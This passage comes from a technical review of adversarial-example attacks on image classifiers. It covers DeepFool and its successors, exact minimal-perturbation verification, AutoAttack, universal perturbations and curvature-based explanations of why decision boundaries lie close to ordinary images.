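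Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say that for curved boundaries, the multi-class search is greedy and not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation. They add that if the image is close enough to one boundary, the search behaves like the two-class version and has the same convergence guarantee. But the search is only guaranteed to reach the boundary, and may not reach it at the point closest to the image.

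This can happen even with two classes and a simple curve. Let f(x) = 1 − x₂ − x₁², and start from (0, 0), where the score is 1. The gradient there is (0, −1), so DeepFool moves straight up to (0, 1). The score at that point is 0, so DeepFool reaches the boundary in one step of length 1. The boundary is the curve x₂ = 1 − x₁², which bends down towards the starting point on both sides. Its nearest points are (0.707, 0.5) and (−0.707, 0.5), at a distance of 0.866. DeepFool's perturbation is about 15% too long because the gradient at the start contains no information about the bend.

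### Other norms

The same procedure works for other measures of size, with changes only to steps 3 and 4. For the l-infinity norm, suppose every pixel value may move by at most e. The most that a linear score gap can then change is e times the sum of the absolute values of its gradient, written ‖v‖₁, and this happens when every value moves by the full e in the helpful direction. The distance to a rival's boundary is therefore |gₖ| / ‖vₖ‖₁, and the step towards the nearest one is

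rᵢ = |gₘ| sign(vₘ) / ‖vₘ‖₁.

In the three-class example, B's boundary is now 10/(3 + 4) = 1.43 away and C's is still 3 away. The perturbation is (1.43, 1.43). Its largest change is smaller than the 1.6 in the l2 solution, but its l2 length is slightly greater, at 2.02 instead of 2.

This step closely resembles the fast gradient sign method. For a linear two-class model such as logistic regression, the directions are identical, and Goodfellow and colleagues point out that their method is exact in that case. On a deep network, DeepFool improves on it by calculating how far to move for each image separately, comparing the rival classes, and updating its direction with new gradients.

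### Perturbation sizes and running times

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared the three attacks on six networks. For MNIST they used a fully connected network and LeNet, a small convolutional network. For CIFAR-10 they used another LeNet and Network in Network (NIN), a more accurate convolutional design. For ImageNet they used GoogLeNet and CaffeNet, a close variant of AlexNet.

The fast gradient sign method needs a value for ε, and the group chose the smallest one that made a network misclassify 90% of the images. They could not use 100% because on some datasets the method failed on some images no matter how large ε was. The table gives the l2 length of the perturbation divided by that of the image, averaged over the images, with the time per image in brackets.

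| Network | Test error | DeepFool | L-BFGS | Fast gradient sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 1% | 0.20 (0.11 s) | 0.25 (over 4 s) | 1.0 (0.02 s) |
| Fully connected (MNIST) | 1.7% | 0.11 (0.05 s) | 0.12 (over 2 s) | 0.39 (0.01 s) |
| NIN (CIFAR-10) | 11.5% | 0.023 (1.1 s) | 0.024 (over 50 s) | 0.12 (0.18 s) |
| LeNet (CIFAR-10) | 22.6% | 0.030 (0.22 s) | 0.039 (over 7 s) | 0.13 (0.05 s) |
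| CaffeNet (ImageNet) | 42.6% | 0.0027 (0.51 s) | not run | 0.035 (0.05 s) |
| GoogLeNet (ImageNet) | 31.3% | 0.0019 (0.80 s) | not run | 0.047 (0.08 s) |

The MNIST and CIFAR-10 times are for a 2015 laptop without GPU support, so only the ratios still matter. DeepFool was more than 30 times as fast as L-BFGS on all four networks tested with both methods. It took about four to ten times as long as the fast gradient sign method. DeepFool typically needed fewer than three rounds to change the label, which suggests that the networks' scores are close to linear over such short distances.

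DeepFool's perturbations were also 4% to 23% shorter than those from L-BFGS. Some of this difference may arise because Szegedy and colleagues' L-BFGS attack keeps every pixel value between black and white, while DeepFool as published does not. On MNIST, where most pixels are already black, allowing values below black gives an attack considerably more freedom. DeepFool's speed advantage is much too large to be explained this way.

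The fast gradient sign method's perturbations were 3.5 to 5 times as large as DeepFool's in l2 norm on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 13 to 25 times as large on ImageNet. For LeNet on MNIST, their l2 norm was as large as that of the digit images. But the l2 comparison puts the sign method at a disadvantage, because it is designed for the l-infinity norm and changes every pixel by the full amount.

A fairer comparison uses the l-infinity version of DeepFool and divides the largest change in the perturbation by the largest value in the image. By this measure the averages for DeepFool and the sign method were 0.10 and 0.26 for LeNet on MNIST, 0.04 and 0.11 for the fully connected network, 0.008 and 0.024 for NIN, and 0.015 and 0.028 for LeNet on CIFAR-10. DeepFool's perturbations were still smaller, by a factor of about two to three. This probably overstates its advantage on a typical image. The sign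 method used one ε for the whole dataset, large enough to change the label of 90% of the images, and many of them would have changed label at a smaller value. DeepFool's perturbations were fitted to each image, but its average also includes the hardest images, on which the sign method failed.

The ImageNet perturbations are extremely small. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) reports that the average ImageNet photograph has an l2 length of about 50,000 when pixel values run from 0 to 255. GoogLeNet's ratio of 0.0019 therefore gives a perturbation length of roughly 95, or 0.37 on the scale from 0 to 1, compared with the benchmark limit of 3.0. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an image, the perturbation would change each value by about a quarter of the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. Saving the image in the usual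 format would round these decimal changes, which would badly distort the perturbation or erase most of it.

For CaffeNet the same conversion gives about 0.53, roughly a fifth of the length of the perturbations that made AlexNet classify images as ostriches. Those perturbations had to produce one particular label, while DeepFool could use whichever wrong label was nearest. The DeepFool paper's text somewhat overstates its result by describing perturbations 1,000 times smaller than the image. The ratios in its table mean about 370 times smaller for CaffeNet and 530 times for GoogLeNet.

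The more accurate of the two networks was harder to fool on MNIST but easier to fool on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Two networks per dataset are too few to establish a trend, but they do show that a lower test error doesn't guarantee that the decision boundary is farther from the inputs.

### Fine-tuning on perturbed images

The group also used DeepFool to try to make networks more robust. They trained each of the four MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks for five more epochs, or passes through the training set, using only perturbed images with their original labels. These images stayed the same through all five epochs. The learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each update, was half its earlier value. For comparison, the group repeated the procedure with fast-gradient-sign images and with unperturbed images.

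Fine-tuning on DeepFool images increased the average perturbation needed to fool a network by 50% for the MNIST networks and about 40% for NIN. The improvement was already substantial after one epoch. Fine-tuning on fast-gradient-sign images made some networks easier to fool and raised the test error of all four on ordinary images.

| Network | Test error with no perturbed images | After DeepFool images | After fast-gradient-sign images |
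|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 1% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| Fully connected (MNIST) | 1.7% | 1.5% | 4.9% |
| NIN (CIFAR-10) | 11.5% | 11.2% | 21.2% |
| LeNet (CIFAR-10) | 22.6% | 20.0% | 28.6% |

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspected that the sign perturbations did harm because they were too large. To test this, they fine-tuned a network on DeepFool perturbations multiplied by 1, 2 or 3. The directions stayed the same, but the network became less robust as the multiplier increased. One of their MNIST illustrations shows a possible reason. DeepFool changes a "1" just enough for the network to read it as a "7", and enlarging that change can make the digit look more like a real 7. The training label is still "1", so the network learns from a wrong label.

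The experiment is good evidence that size matters, since it holds the direction constant, but it doesn't show that size was the only problem with the sign images. Mądry and colleagues later found that networks trained on large one-step sign perturbations overfit to them, because the method produces such a restricted set of changes that a network can learn to recognise them without resisting projected gradient descent at all. These networks also did poorly on ordinary images, as in the table. Goodfellow and colleagues had reported a lower test error from training with sign perturbations, but they mixed in unperturbed images and kept generating new perturbations as the network changed.

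The gains of 40% and 50% also warrant caution, because the group measured them with DeepFool, the same attack that had supplied the training images. The measured distance can rise because the boundary has moved away or because DeepFool has become worse at finding the boundary's nearest point. Testing with a second strong attack would have helped distinguish these two causes.

### When a weak attack measures robustness

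A related experiment in the paper shows how much the choice of attack can affect measured robustness. The researchers again fine-tuned NIN on fast-gradient-sign images, this time with the learning rate cut by 90%, and measured its robustness after each epoch with both DeepFool and the fast gradient sign method. They divided each result by the same attack's result for the original network to get the relative change. The fast gradient sign method overstated the benefit of the training and missed a loss of robustness after the first epoch that DeepFool detected.

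Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute the difference to the sign method's lack of precision. But the network had been trained on sign-method perturbations, so some of the exaggeration may be due to overfitting of the sort that Mądry's group described. In either case, relying on the sign method alone would have led to the wrong conclusion about this network. An attack's error can vary from one network to another and change with training, so the attack can rank networks incorrectly, which would not happen if it overestimated every distance by the same factor.

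### Why fixed examples gave way to adversarial training

Fine-tuning on a fixed set of perturbed images did not last as a defence, because an attacker can compute new perturbations for the fine-tuned network. In *Evaluating a Simple Retraining Strategy as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, Thakur, Ding and Li (2020) added 50,000 DeepFool images to the CIFAR-10 training set and retrained a network. The retrained network correctly classified 90.13% of a separate set of DeepFool images. When they ran DeepFool again on the retrained network, it fooled the network on 99% of images, the same rate as before retraining.

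The second figure, the 99% fooling rate, is weaker evidence against retraining than it looks. DeepFool has no size limit and keeps going until the label changes, so it should succeed almost every time on nearly any network. The retrained network could have had the same fooling rate even if it needed larger perturbations, as the networks in the original experiments did. The experiment does show that high accuracy on old adversarial examples is a poor predictor of accuracy on new ones.

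The 2016 work on universal perturbations provides a better test because it limits the size of the change. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that changes the labels a network gives to most images when added to them. The group built such patterns for VGG-F, an ImageNet network, changing no pixel value by more than 10 on a scale from 0 to 255. The best pattern changed 93.7% of the labels. They then made a pool of ten patterns and fine-tuned the network for five epochs, using these to perturb half of the training images on average. A new pattern with the same size limit still changed 76.2% of the labels. When they repeated the procedure with a new pool, the rate was 80.0%.

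Adversarial training avoids this problem because its perturbations never go out of date. It takes far more computation, since the attack adds several gradient calculations to each weight update. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) still describes this kind of training as the most effective defence against adversarial examples.

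## How close to the true minimum do DeepFool and later attacks come?

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool only with other attacks. The comparison showed that DeepFool's perturbations were shorter, but not how much shorter they could have been. Finding that out requires either the true minimum or a much stronger attack.

### Upper bounds, lower bounds and exact answers

The length of any successful perturbation is an upper bound on the minimum. More searching can lower this bound, but it can't show that no shorter perturbation exists.

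A lower bound requires an argument about every image within some distance. The Lipschitz guarantee is one such argument, and other methods calculate, layer by layer, the range of values each unit could take. These other methods are fast because they replace the set of possible outputs with a larger set of simpler shape, but the larger set may contain wrong answers that no image within that distance produces. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, checked several of these bounds on small MNIST networks. In the l-infinity norm, the best lower bound was less than half the true minimum.

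They could check because they had computed the true minimum. Their method works for networks built from linear operations and ReLU units, which output y = max(0, z) for an input z. Suppose z is known to lie between l and u, with l negative and u positive. The method adds a switch a, which is either 0 or 1, and four constraints:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u · a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

The first and third constraints force y to be 0 when a = 0, and the second and fourth force y to equal z when a = 1. The rest of the network is already linear, so finding the smallest perturbation that changes the label becomes a mixed-integer program, for which exact solvers exist.

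Each additional switch doubles the number of possible settings, and the problem is NP-hard in general. It is manageable because most units cannot switch within a small region around an image. In one convolutional network with 4,804 ReLUs, only about 121 could switch within an l-infinity distance of 0.1, and the solver took an average of 3.5 seconds per image. In another network with the same architecture but different training, about 546 could switch, and the average time was 136 seconds.

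Exact answers also show that projected gradient descent can underestimate a network's error. For the first of these networks, the error measured with the attack was 4.11% for perturbations of up to 0.1, while the exact figure was 4.38%. For a network trained to withstand perturbations of up to 0.4, the attack gave an error of 39.2% at that size, while the true error was 49.0%. The attack was far more likely to miss an image whose minimal perturbation was only slightly below the limit.

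### Attacks compared with exact minima

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, compared the perturbations found by the Carlini-Wagner attack, described below, with the true minimum. They used Reluplex, a solver that either finds an adversarial example within a given distance or proves that none exists. The minimum had to lie between zero and the length of the attack's perturbation, and they repeatedly halved this range until it was narrower than 0.001.

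Their MNIST network had fewer than 100 hidden units and classified 97% of digits correctly. They tried to turn each of ten digits into the nine others, which made 90 runs. Reluplex finished 38 of these runs in the l-infinity norm. For those 38, the attack's perturbations averaged 0.042 and the true minima 0.038, and the average gap per run was about 12%. The unfinished runs needed larger perturbations, so the finished ones may not be typical.

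The gap also varied a lot. In many runs the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the perturbation the attack found, because gradient descent had settled in the wrong local minimum. When the researchers started the search a small step towards the true minimum, the attack found it. Random starting steps did not help much.

In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) ran a larger test with seven methods, including DeepFool, the Carlini-Wagner attack, projected gradient descent and random noise. For each of about 4,500 MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, they kept the smallest l-infinity perturbation that any method found. On average, this perturbation was 4.1% larger than the exact minimum for MNIST and 2.2% larger for CIFAR-10. The excess was close to proportional to the true distance, and a straight line predicted the true distance from the attacks' distance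 almost perfectly (R² above 0.99). For ranking networks, this proportionality matters more than the size of the excess.

These results come from small networks, with at most about 80,000 weights and no more than 56% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The averages also leave out the 12% to 16% of cases in which the solver could not establish the exact minimum. Even with networks this small, the whole project took about 45,000 processor-core hours. For networks of ordinary size, nobody has exact minima to compare with, so researchers have to judge each attack against the best result from many others.

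### Where DeepFool loses accuracy

DeepFool computes each step from the current point and never checks whether the steps add up to a short route from the original image. Suppose an image has two pixel values and starts at (0, 0), and the boundary is the vertical line x₁ = 3. Because the score is curved, the first gradient points partly in the wrong direction, and DeepFool moves by (1, 2). The second gradient points straight at the boundary, and DeepFool moves by (2, 0). The total perturbation is (3, 2), which has length 3.6, although (3, 0), with length 3, would have reached the boundary.

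The perturbation that reaches the nearest boundary point must be perpendicular to the boundary. Otherwise, moving its endpoint along the boundary could make it shorter. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tested for this by measuring the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the gradient at its endpoint, which is 1 when the perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary. On CIFAR-10, DeepFool's average cosine was 0.89 for a small LeNet but only 0.14 for ResNet-18 and 0.21 for WRN-28-10, two much larger convolutional networks.

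DeepFool also goes too far along its chosen direction. When the group shrank DeepFool's perturbations for ResNet-18, the share that still changed the label dropped sharply only once the perturbations were about 10% shorter. This excess is larger than DeepFool's deliberate 2% overshoot, but small compared with its error in direction.

The basic DeepFool algorithm also ignores the valid pixel range. Clipping the pixel values afterwards gives a valid image but may restore the original label.

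### The successors

Carlini and Wagner kept the penalty approach of the L-BFGS attack and changed the loss. For a target class t, their attack minimises

‖r‖₂² + c · max(maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x + r) − Zₜ(x + r), 0),

where Zᵢ is the score of class i before the network converts scores to probabilities. The second term is the amount by which the target trails the leading class. It becomes zero as soon as the target leads, and from then on the optimiser only tries to shorten r. The usual training loss would go on rewarding greater confidence in the wrong label. Here c multiplies the misclassification term, so the shortest perturbation comes from the smallest c that works. To respect the pixel range, the attack writes each value as (tanh(w) + 1)/2, which lies between 0 and 1 for every w, and optimises w instead.

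Searching for c takes many runs. Decoupled direction and norm (DDN) does not need c because it handles the perturbation's direction and length separately. In each round it takes a gradient step of a set length, then rescales the whole perturbation to a chosen radius around the original image. It reduces the radius by a few percent for the next round if the label has changed, and otherwise increases it by a few percent. The perturbed image moves back and forth across the boundary while the perturbation's direction improves. Detours do not accumulate as they do in DeepFool, because DDN always measures the radius from the original image.

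The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) extends this idea from l2 to the l0, l1 and l-infinity norms. It stores the smallest successful perturbation so far and, after a success, uses that perturbation's size to set the next radius. The adjustments get smaller as the search goes on.

The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) is more like DeepFool. It also replaces the boundary with a flat approximation, but restricts its search to points with valid pixel values. It finds the point on the approximation nearest to the current image and the one nearest to the original, then moves to a weighted average of the two. Each time it reaches a misclassified image, it goes part of the way back towards the original and continues from there.

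SuperDeepFool, by Abdollahpoorrostam's group, adds one operation to DeepFool. It runs DeepFool until the label changes, takes the gradient w of the score gap at that point, and keeps only the part of the total perturbation r that lies along w:

r ← (r · w / ‖w‖₂²) w.

In the example above, w is horizontal at the end, so (3, 2) becomes (3, 0). If the projected image has its original label again, the procedure repeats. Projecting after a full DeepFool run worked better than projecting after every step, with a median perturbation length of 0.10 compared with 0.13 on one CIFAR-10 network.

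The projection can't correct every mistake. When the boundary is the curve x₂ = 1 − x₁², DeepFool moves the point (0, 0) to (0, 1). This perturbation is longer than the minimum, but it is already perpendicular to the boundary, so the projection leaves it unchanged.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared the attacks by the median l2 length of their perturbations and by the number of gradients computed per image, shown in brackets. ALMA, another penalty method, adjusts the weight of the penalty during a single run.

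| Attack | CIFAR-10, standard training | ImageNet, standard training | ImageNet, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.26 (14) | 0.31 (23) | 1.36 (34) |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.12 (90,000) | 0.21 (82,667) | 1.17 (52,000) |
| DDN | 0.13 (100) | 0.17 (1,000) | 1.10 (1,000) |
| FAB | 0.11 (100) | 0.10 (900) | 0.81 (900) |
| FMN | 0.11 (100) | 0.10 (1,000) | 0.82 (1,000) |
| ALMA | 0.10 (100) | 0.10 (100) | 0.85 (100) |
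| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 (25) | 0.09 (37) | 0.80 (49) |

In a comparison run by its own designers, SuperDeepFool's main advantage over FAB, FMN and ALMA was speed, since all four found perturbations of nearly the same length. On an MNIST network trained to resist perturbations, ALMA's were slightly shorter, with a median length of 1.26 against SuperDeepFool's 1.37, but ALMA needed 1,000 gradients instead of 52. DeepFool's median on that network was 5.31, and the Carlini-Wagner attack fooled the network on fewer than 5% of the images.

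DeepFool's perturbations for the two ImageNet networks were 3.4 and 1.7 times as long as SuperDeepFool's. DeepFool's early results therefore understate how close the boundaries are, which strengthens the finding that they are very close. DeepFool is less reliable for comparing networks. Adversarial training made the ImageNet network about four times as robust by DeepFool's medians, but about nine times as robust by SuperDeepFool's.

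### Which attacks come closest?

In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing each up to 2,000 forward and backward passes through the network per image. To include attacks that work at a fixed perturbation size, they doubled or halved the size until they had one size that succeeded and one that failed, then narrowed the gap between the two.

Each attack was scored against the shortest perturbation that any attack had found for each image. An attack scores 100% if it matches that length on every image, and 0% if it never succeeds with a perturbation as short as the longest of these.

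On five CIFAR-10 networks, DDN and APGD tied for first in the l2 norm, each averaging 92.9%. APGD is a version of projected gradient descent that automatically shortens its steps when progress stalls. FMN scored 90.8%. In the l-infinity norm, the two versions of APGD scored highest, at about 97.5%. DeepFool scored about 41% in l2 and 47% in l-infinity, though it used a fraction of the computation. On the one network without any defence, the original DeepFool code scored 67% with 28 passes per image, while DDN scored 98% with about 2,000. SuperDeepFool was not among the 20 attacks tested.

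The choice of software sometimes mattered more than the choice of attack. In the l1 norm on CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% with its original code but only about 26% in a popular library, which by default started the search from five random points and used up the allowed passes. In the l2 norm on ImageNet, the original code scored only 36.2%, against 95.9% for another library that used a different default loss. The group also found five programming errors, some of which made attacks crash. A researcher who uses a poor implementation could easily mistake the attack's failures for robustness in the network.

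No attack scored 100%, so each one missed shorter perturbations that others found. Scionis and colleagues therefore divided a fixed number of passes among several attacks. Their procedure starts with no passes assigned and repeatedly gives more to whichever attack would raise the combined score most per pass. A good attack adds little to a combination if the others already succeed on the same images. The resulting l2 combination does not include DDN, even though DDN came first in AttackBench.

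With 12,000 passes per image, the combinations matched or beat AutoAttack, the usual standard, on 12 of 13 new networks in l2 and 10 of 13 in l-infinity. The differences were mostly small. In l2, AutoAttack scored between 93.7% and 99.99%, and the combinations between 98.4% and 99.95%. The same pool of attacks defined a perfect score, so an image on which every attack in the pool failed would not lower any score.

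### Hidden gradients and AutoAttack

Some networks look robust because the attack relies on misleading gradients. For the picture with a score of 7.1 for "cat" and 6.8 for "dog", multiplying all the network's scores by 1,000 widens the gap from 0.3 to 300 but leaves the decision boundary where it was. The computer then rounds the probability of "dog" to zero. The gradient of the usual loss also rounds to zero, so the fast gradient sign method leaves the image unchanged. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack avoid this particular problem because they use the scores themselves.

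DeepFool also performs poorly against other defences. One of the AttackBench networks keeps only the strongest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which activations are kept, so the scores jump and the gradient is a poor guide to the scores a short distance away. In the l2 norm, DeepFool and FAB scored about 1% on this network, while the best version of APGD scored 95.8%. DeepFool still changed the label of over 90% of the images, but with perturbations far longer than necessary. DeepFool and FAB probably did worse because they use the gradient's length to calculate the distance to the boundary, whereas APGD uses only its direction and stays within a fixed distance of the original image.

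This has been a serious problem for research on defences. Carlini, Katz and colleagues report that other researchers soon broke seven of the defences accepted at ICLR 2018. According to Tjeng's group, they did this by getting around hidden gradients.

AutoAttack is a response to such failures. It runs four attacks in sequence and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail. The first two are versions of APGD with different losses. One of these losses divides the score gap by another difference between scores, so multiplying every score by 1,000 doesn't change it. The third attack is FAB. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes to square patches and uses only the resulting scores, so it needs no gradients. If it succeeds on many images where the other three failed, the network's gradients are probably masked.

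Even AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. When Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues replaced one of its APGD attacks with SuperDeepFool, measured robust accuracy fell by about four percentage points for two of six adversarially trained networks and rose by 0.8 points for another.

Exact verification can rule out hidden gradients because the solver does not follow gradients. Carlini and colleagues used it to check adversarial training on their small MNIST network. In the 35 cases that Reluplex finished for the network both with and without adversarial training, the average minimal perturbation rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. In those cases, the training had actually moved the boundary away from the images.

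## Why do decision boundaries pass so close to ordinary images?

SuperDeepFool found perturbations with a median l2 length of 0.09 for an ImageNet network with standard training. On the same scale, the average ImageNet photograph has a length of about 196, which is its distance from an entirely black image. The decision boundary is therefore some 2,000 times closer to a typical photograph than a black image is. These measurements do not explain why a network that classifies photographs well should have boundaries so near them.

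### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed an explanation that needs only a linear classifier. Within an l-infinity limit of ε, a linear score w · x rises most when every pixel value moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. With n values and an average weight size of m, the score rises by

ε × m × n.

Suppose an image has 150,528 values, the weights average 0.01 in absolute value, and each value changes by 2/255 in the direction that raises the score. Each change adds less than 0.0001 to the score, but together they add 2/255 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 11.8. If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel out, and the total is typically about 2/255 × 0.01 × √150,528, or 0.03, assuming weights of similar size. A shift of 11.8 would overturn most predictions, but a shift of 0.03 would not close the gap of 0.3 between "cat" and "dog" in the earlier example.

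The linear explanation is hard to reconcile with the 2014 conjecture that adversarial examples lie in rare pockets. If the score is linear, any perturbation with a positive component along w moves the input toward the wrong class, and a larger one moves it further, so the misclassified inputs form one broad region. Goodfellow's group tested a maxout network on a handwritten 4, moving the image along the fast-gradient-sign direction by varying amounts ε. The network's scores changed almost linearly with ε, and the wrong labels stayed the same over a wide range of ε.

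Broad regions also make transfer less surprising, but they don't explain why different networks often assign the same wrong label. Goodfellow's group suggested that networks trained on the same data all resemble the linear classifier that the data would produce. To test this, they gave adversarial examples made for the maxout network to two simpler models, and compared each model's labels with the maxout network's on the examples that both got wrong. The labels matched 84.6% of the time for a linear softmax classifier and 54.3% of the time for a radial basis function network, whose units respond only near particular points. The difference supports the hypothesis, but 54.3% is still a lot of agreement for such a different model, and the group acknowledged that linearity does not explain all the errors that networks share.

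In the formula ε × m × n, more pixels mean more vulnerability only if the weights stay the same size. Suppose we double an image's resolution by copying each pixel into a block of four. A linear classifier can then produce the same scores with weights a quarter as large. The attacker's best change has the same effect as before, while random noise has half the effect.

Tanay and Griffin (2016) raised further objections in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They described classes of images on which linear classifiers are not vulnerable to adversarial examples, and noted that the adversarial examples for a linear classifier of 3s and 7s look very different from those for GoogLeNet.

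The most serious problem with the linear explanation is that networks with standard training are not very linear. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) attacked a CIFAR-10 network with l-infinity perturbations of up to 4/255. The network still classified 38.0% of the images correctly under the fast gradient sign method, but only 0.2% under 20 steps of projected gradient descent. On an exactly linear loss, the single step would have done just as well. After the group fine-tuned the network on DeepFool images, it classified 61.0% correctly under the single-step attack and 56.9% under the 20-step attack. The more robust network was thus the more linear one, which is the opposite of what we would expect if linearity were the main cause of vulnerability. The arithmetic behind the linear explanation still shows how a tiny change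 to every pixel can have a large total effect.

### Why random noise does so little

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, worked out how the length of random noise needed to cross a decision boundary relates to the length of the minimal perturbation. Suppose the boundary near an image with d pixel values is flat. Only the part of a change that is perpendicular to the boundary brings the image closer to it. For a random direction, that part is typically about 1/√d of the whole length, so random noise has to be about √d times as long as the minimal perturbation to reach the boundary. For an ImageNet image, √d is 388.

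If an attacker can only use perturbations within a random m-dimensional subspace, the smallest one that changes the classification has length about √(d/m) × r, where d is the number of input dimensions and r is the length of the smallest unrestricted perturbation. An attacker restricted to a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation only about ten times as long as the minimum, which may still be too small to see.

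The group proved a similar result for curved boundaries if the curvature is small. They fitted balls against the boundary from either side and defined curvature as 1 divided by the radius of the tightest-fitting ball. The condition is strict, because for a single random direction on ImageNet, the radius would have to be at least 750,000 times the distance from the image to the boundary. The result may hold for more curved boundaries, but the proof doesn't cover them.

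The experiments used four networks, with 1,000 images each and random subspaces with between a hundredth and a quarter of the image's dimensions. On average, the perturbations were between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted length. The agreement is close, but a hundredth of an ImageNet image's dimensions is still about 1,500, so the experiments do not test the formula for a single random direction. The 2014 MNIST results are a rough check of that case. Half the digits were still classified correctly with noise about 16 times the size of the adversarial perturbations, compared with the formula's factor of √784, or 28.

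In another demonstration, the group limited the perturbation to combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various sizes and positions. One combination, too faint to see, made a network label the picture "pineapple".

Nearly flat boundaries therefore explain how a network can be robust to noise even when its boundaries are very close to ordinary images. But the formula takes the distance r as given, so it can't explain why r is small.

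### One perturbation for many images

In 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built universal perturbations, each a short perturbation that crosses the decision boundaries near many different photographs. They are evidence that these boundaries face in related directions, because no single short perturbation could cross many of them if their directions were unrelated.

Their algorithm starts with an empty pattern v and goes through a set of images. If adding v already changes an image's label, the algorithm skips that image. Otherwise it runs DeepFool from the perturbed image to find the smallest further change that alters the label, adds this change to v, and shrinks v to the permitted size if it is too large. It goes through the set repeatedly until v changes the desired share of the labels.

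The group computed patterns from 10,000 ImageNet photographs and tested them on 50,000 others. When pixel values could change by at most 10 on a scale from 0 to 255, the patterns changed 77.8% to 93.7% of the labels, depending on the network. With an l2 limit of 2,000 on the same scale, about 4% of the average image's length, the range was 82.0% to 90.3%. These rates include images that the network had already misclassified. The patterns are also far from minimal, since DeepFool's perturbations for GoogLeNet had an average l2 length of about 95 on this scale.

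A pattern can work on images very different from those used to make it. A pattern computed from only 500 photographs, one photograph for every two classes, changed more than 30% of GoogLeNet's labels on new images. The patterns also worked on other networks. The pattern made for VGG-19 changed at least 53% of the labels in each of the five other networks, and the one made for GoogLeNet changed 39% to 46%. Most of the perturbed images received one of a few dominant labels, and the group suspected that these labels occupy especially large regions of the image space.

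To find out how the boundaries near different images are related, the group collected the minimal perturbations for many photographs and scaled them to the same length. Each of these vectors is a normal, meaning that it is perpendicular to the boundary near its image. The group then used singular value decomposition to find the directions in which the normals were most concentrated. The normals were concentrated in far fewer directions than random vectors would be.

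A test on new images supported this. Adding a random vector of length 2,000 changed the labels of nearly 38% of the images when the vector lay within the span of the 100 leading directions, and 10% when it was drawn from the full space of about 150,000 dimensions. The pattern computed by the algorithm changed about 85%. Boundaries near unrelated photographs therefore share a small set of sensitive directions, at least in CaffeNet, the network tested.

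### Boundaries that curve in a few directions

For a linear classifier with two classes, all the normals would be the same. A real network's normals differ, partly because it has more classes and partly because its boundaries bend. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) measured this bending near 1,000 CIFAR-10 images by computing principal curvatures, which describe how sharply a surface bends in each of a set of perpendicular directions. In both networks it studied, the boundary was almost flat in most directions and clearly curved in only a few.

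The curved directions were largely the same from image to image. The group found 200 of them using 100 training images, and the boundary also curved strongly along the leading ones near images that they had not used. They then measured how much of various changes lay in the space spanned by these 200 directions, out of 3,072 dimensions in total. The shares below are of squared length, so the parts inside and outside the space add up to 100%.

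| Type of change | LeNet | NIN |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal perturbation | 41% | 36% |
| Random noise | 6% | 6% |
| Difference between two images | 1% | 1% |

Noise inside this space also caused many more errors than noise outside it. The directions in which the networks are most sensitive account for very little of the difference between images (last row).

In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) interpreted the shared, highly curved directions as features that the network associates with particular classes. Moving images along one of these directions raised the associated class's score until it exceeded the others. Even fairly large changes along the flat directions had no noticeable effect on the scores.

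Fawzi's group also tested whether the set of images CaffeNet assigns to a class includes isolated pockets. They took pairs of images that CaffeNet gave the same label and searched for a path between them on which the label never changed. They found a path for every one of the 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs, and for every one of the 1,000 pairs in which the second image was an adversarial example, a picture of something else perturbed to get that label. The adversarial examples therefore belonged to the same connected region as the real members of the class. This doesn't show that the region is wide everywhere, because a connected region can still have long, thin branches.

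### What happens when the curvature is reduced?

Curvature can bring the boundary closer. Suppose the loss has to rise by 1 for the label to change, and its slope at the image is 1. If the loss is linear, the image must move a distance of 1. If the slope itself increases at a rate ν as the image moves, the distance α satisfies

α + να²/2 = 1.

With ν = 2 the distance is 0.62, and with ν = 10 it is 0.36. In their 2018 work on curvature, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds on this distance in many dimensions, assuming the loss is approximately quadratic near the image. They also measured the loss around 100 test images and found that fine-tuning on adversarial examples had greatly reduced its curvature.

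That could have been a side effect of the training, so they tried reducing the curvature directly. Their method, CURE, penalises the squared difference between the gradient of the loss at an image and the gradient a short distance away in the fast-gradient-sign direction. It never trains the network to classify perturbed images. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 after 20 epochs of fine-tuning, with an l-infinity limit of 8/255. Mądry and colleagues reported the figures for adversarial training.

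| Network and measure | Standard training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, robust accuracy | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| ResNet-18, ordinary accuracy | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| WideResNet, robust accuracy | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |
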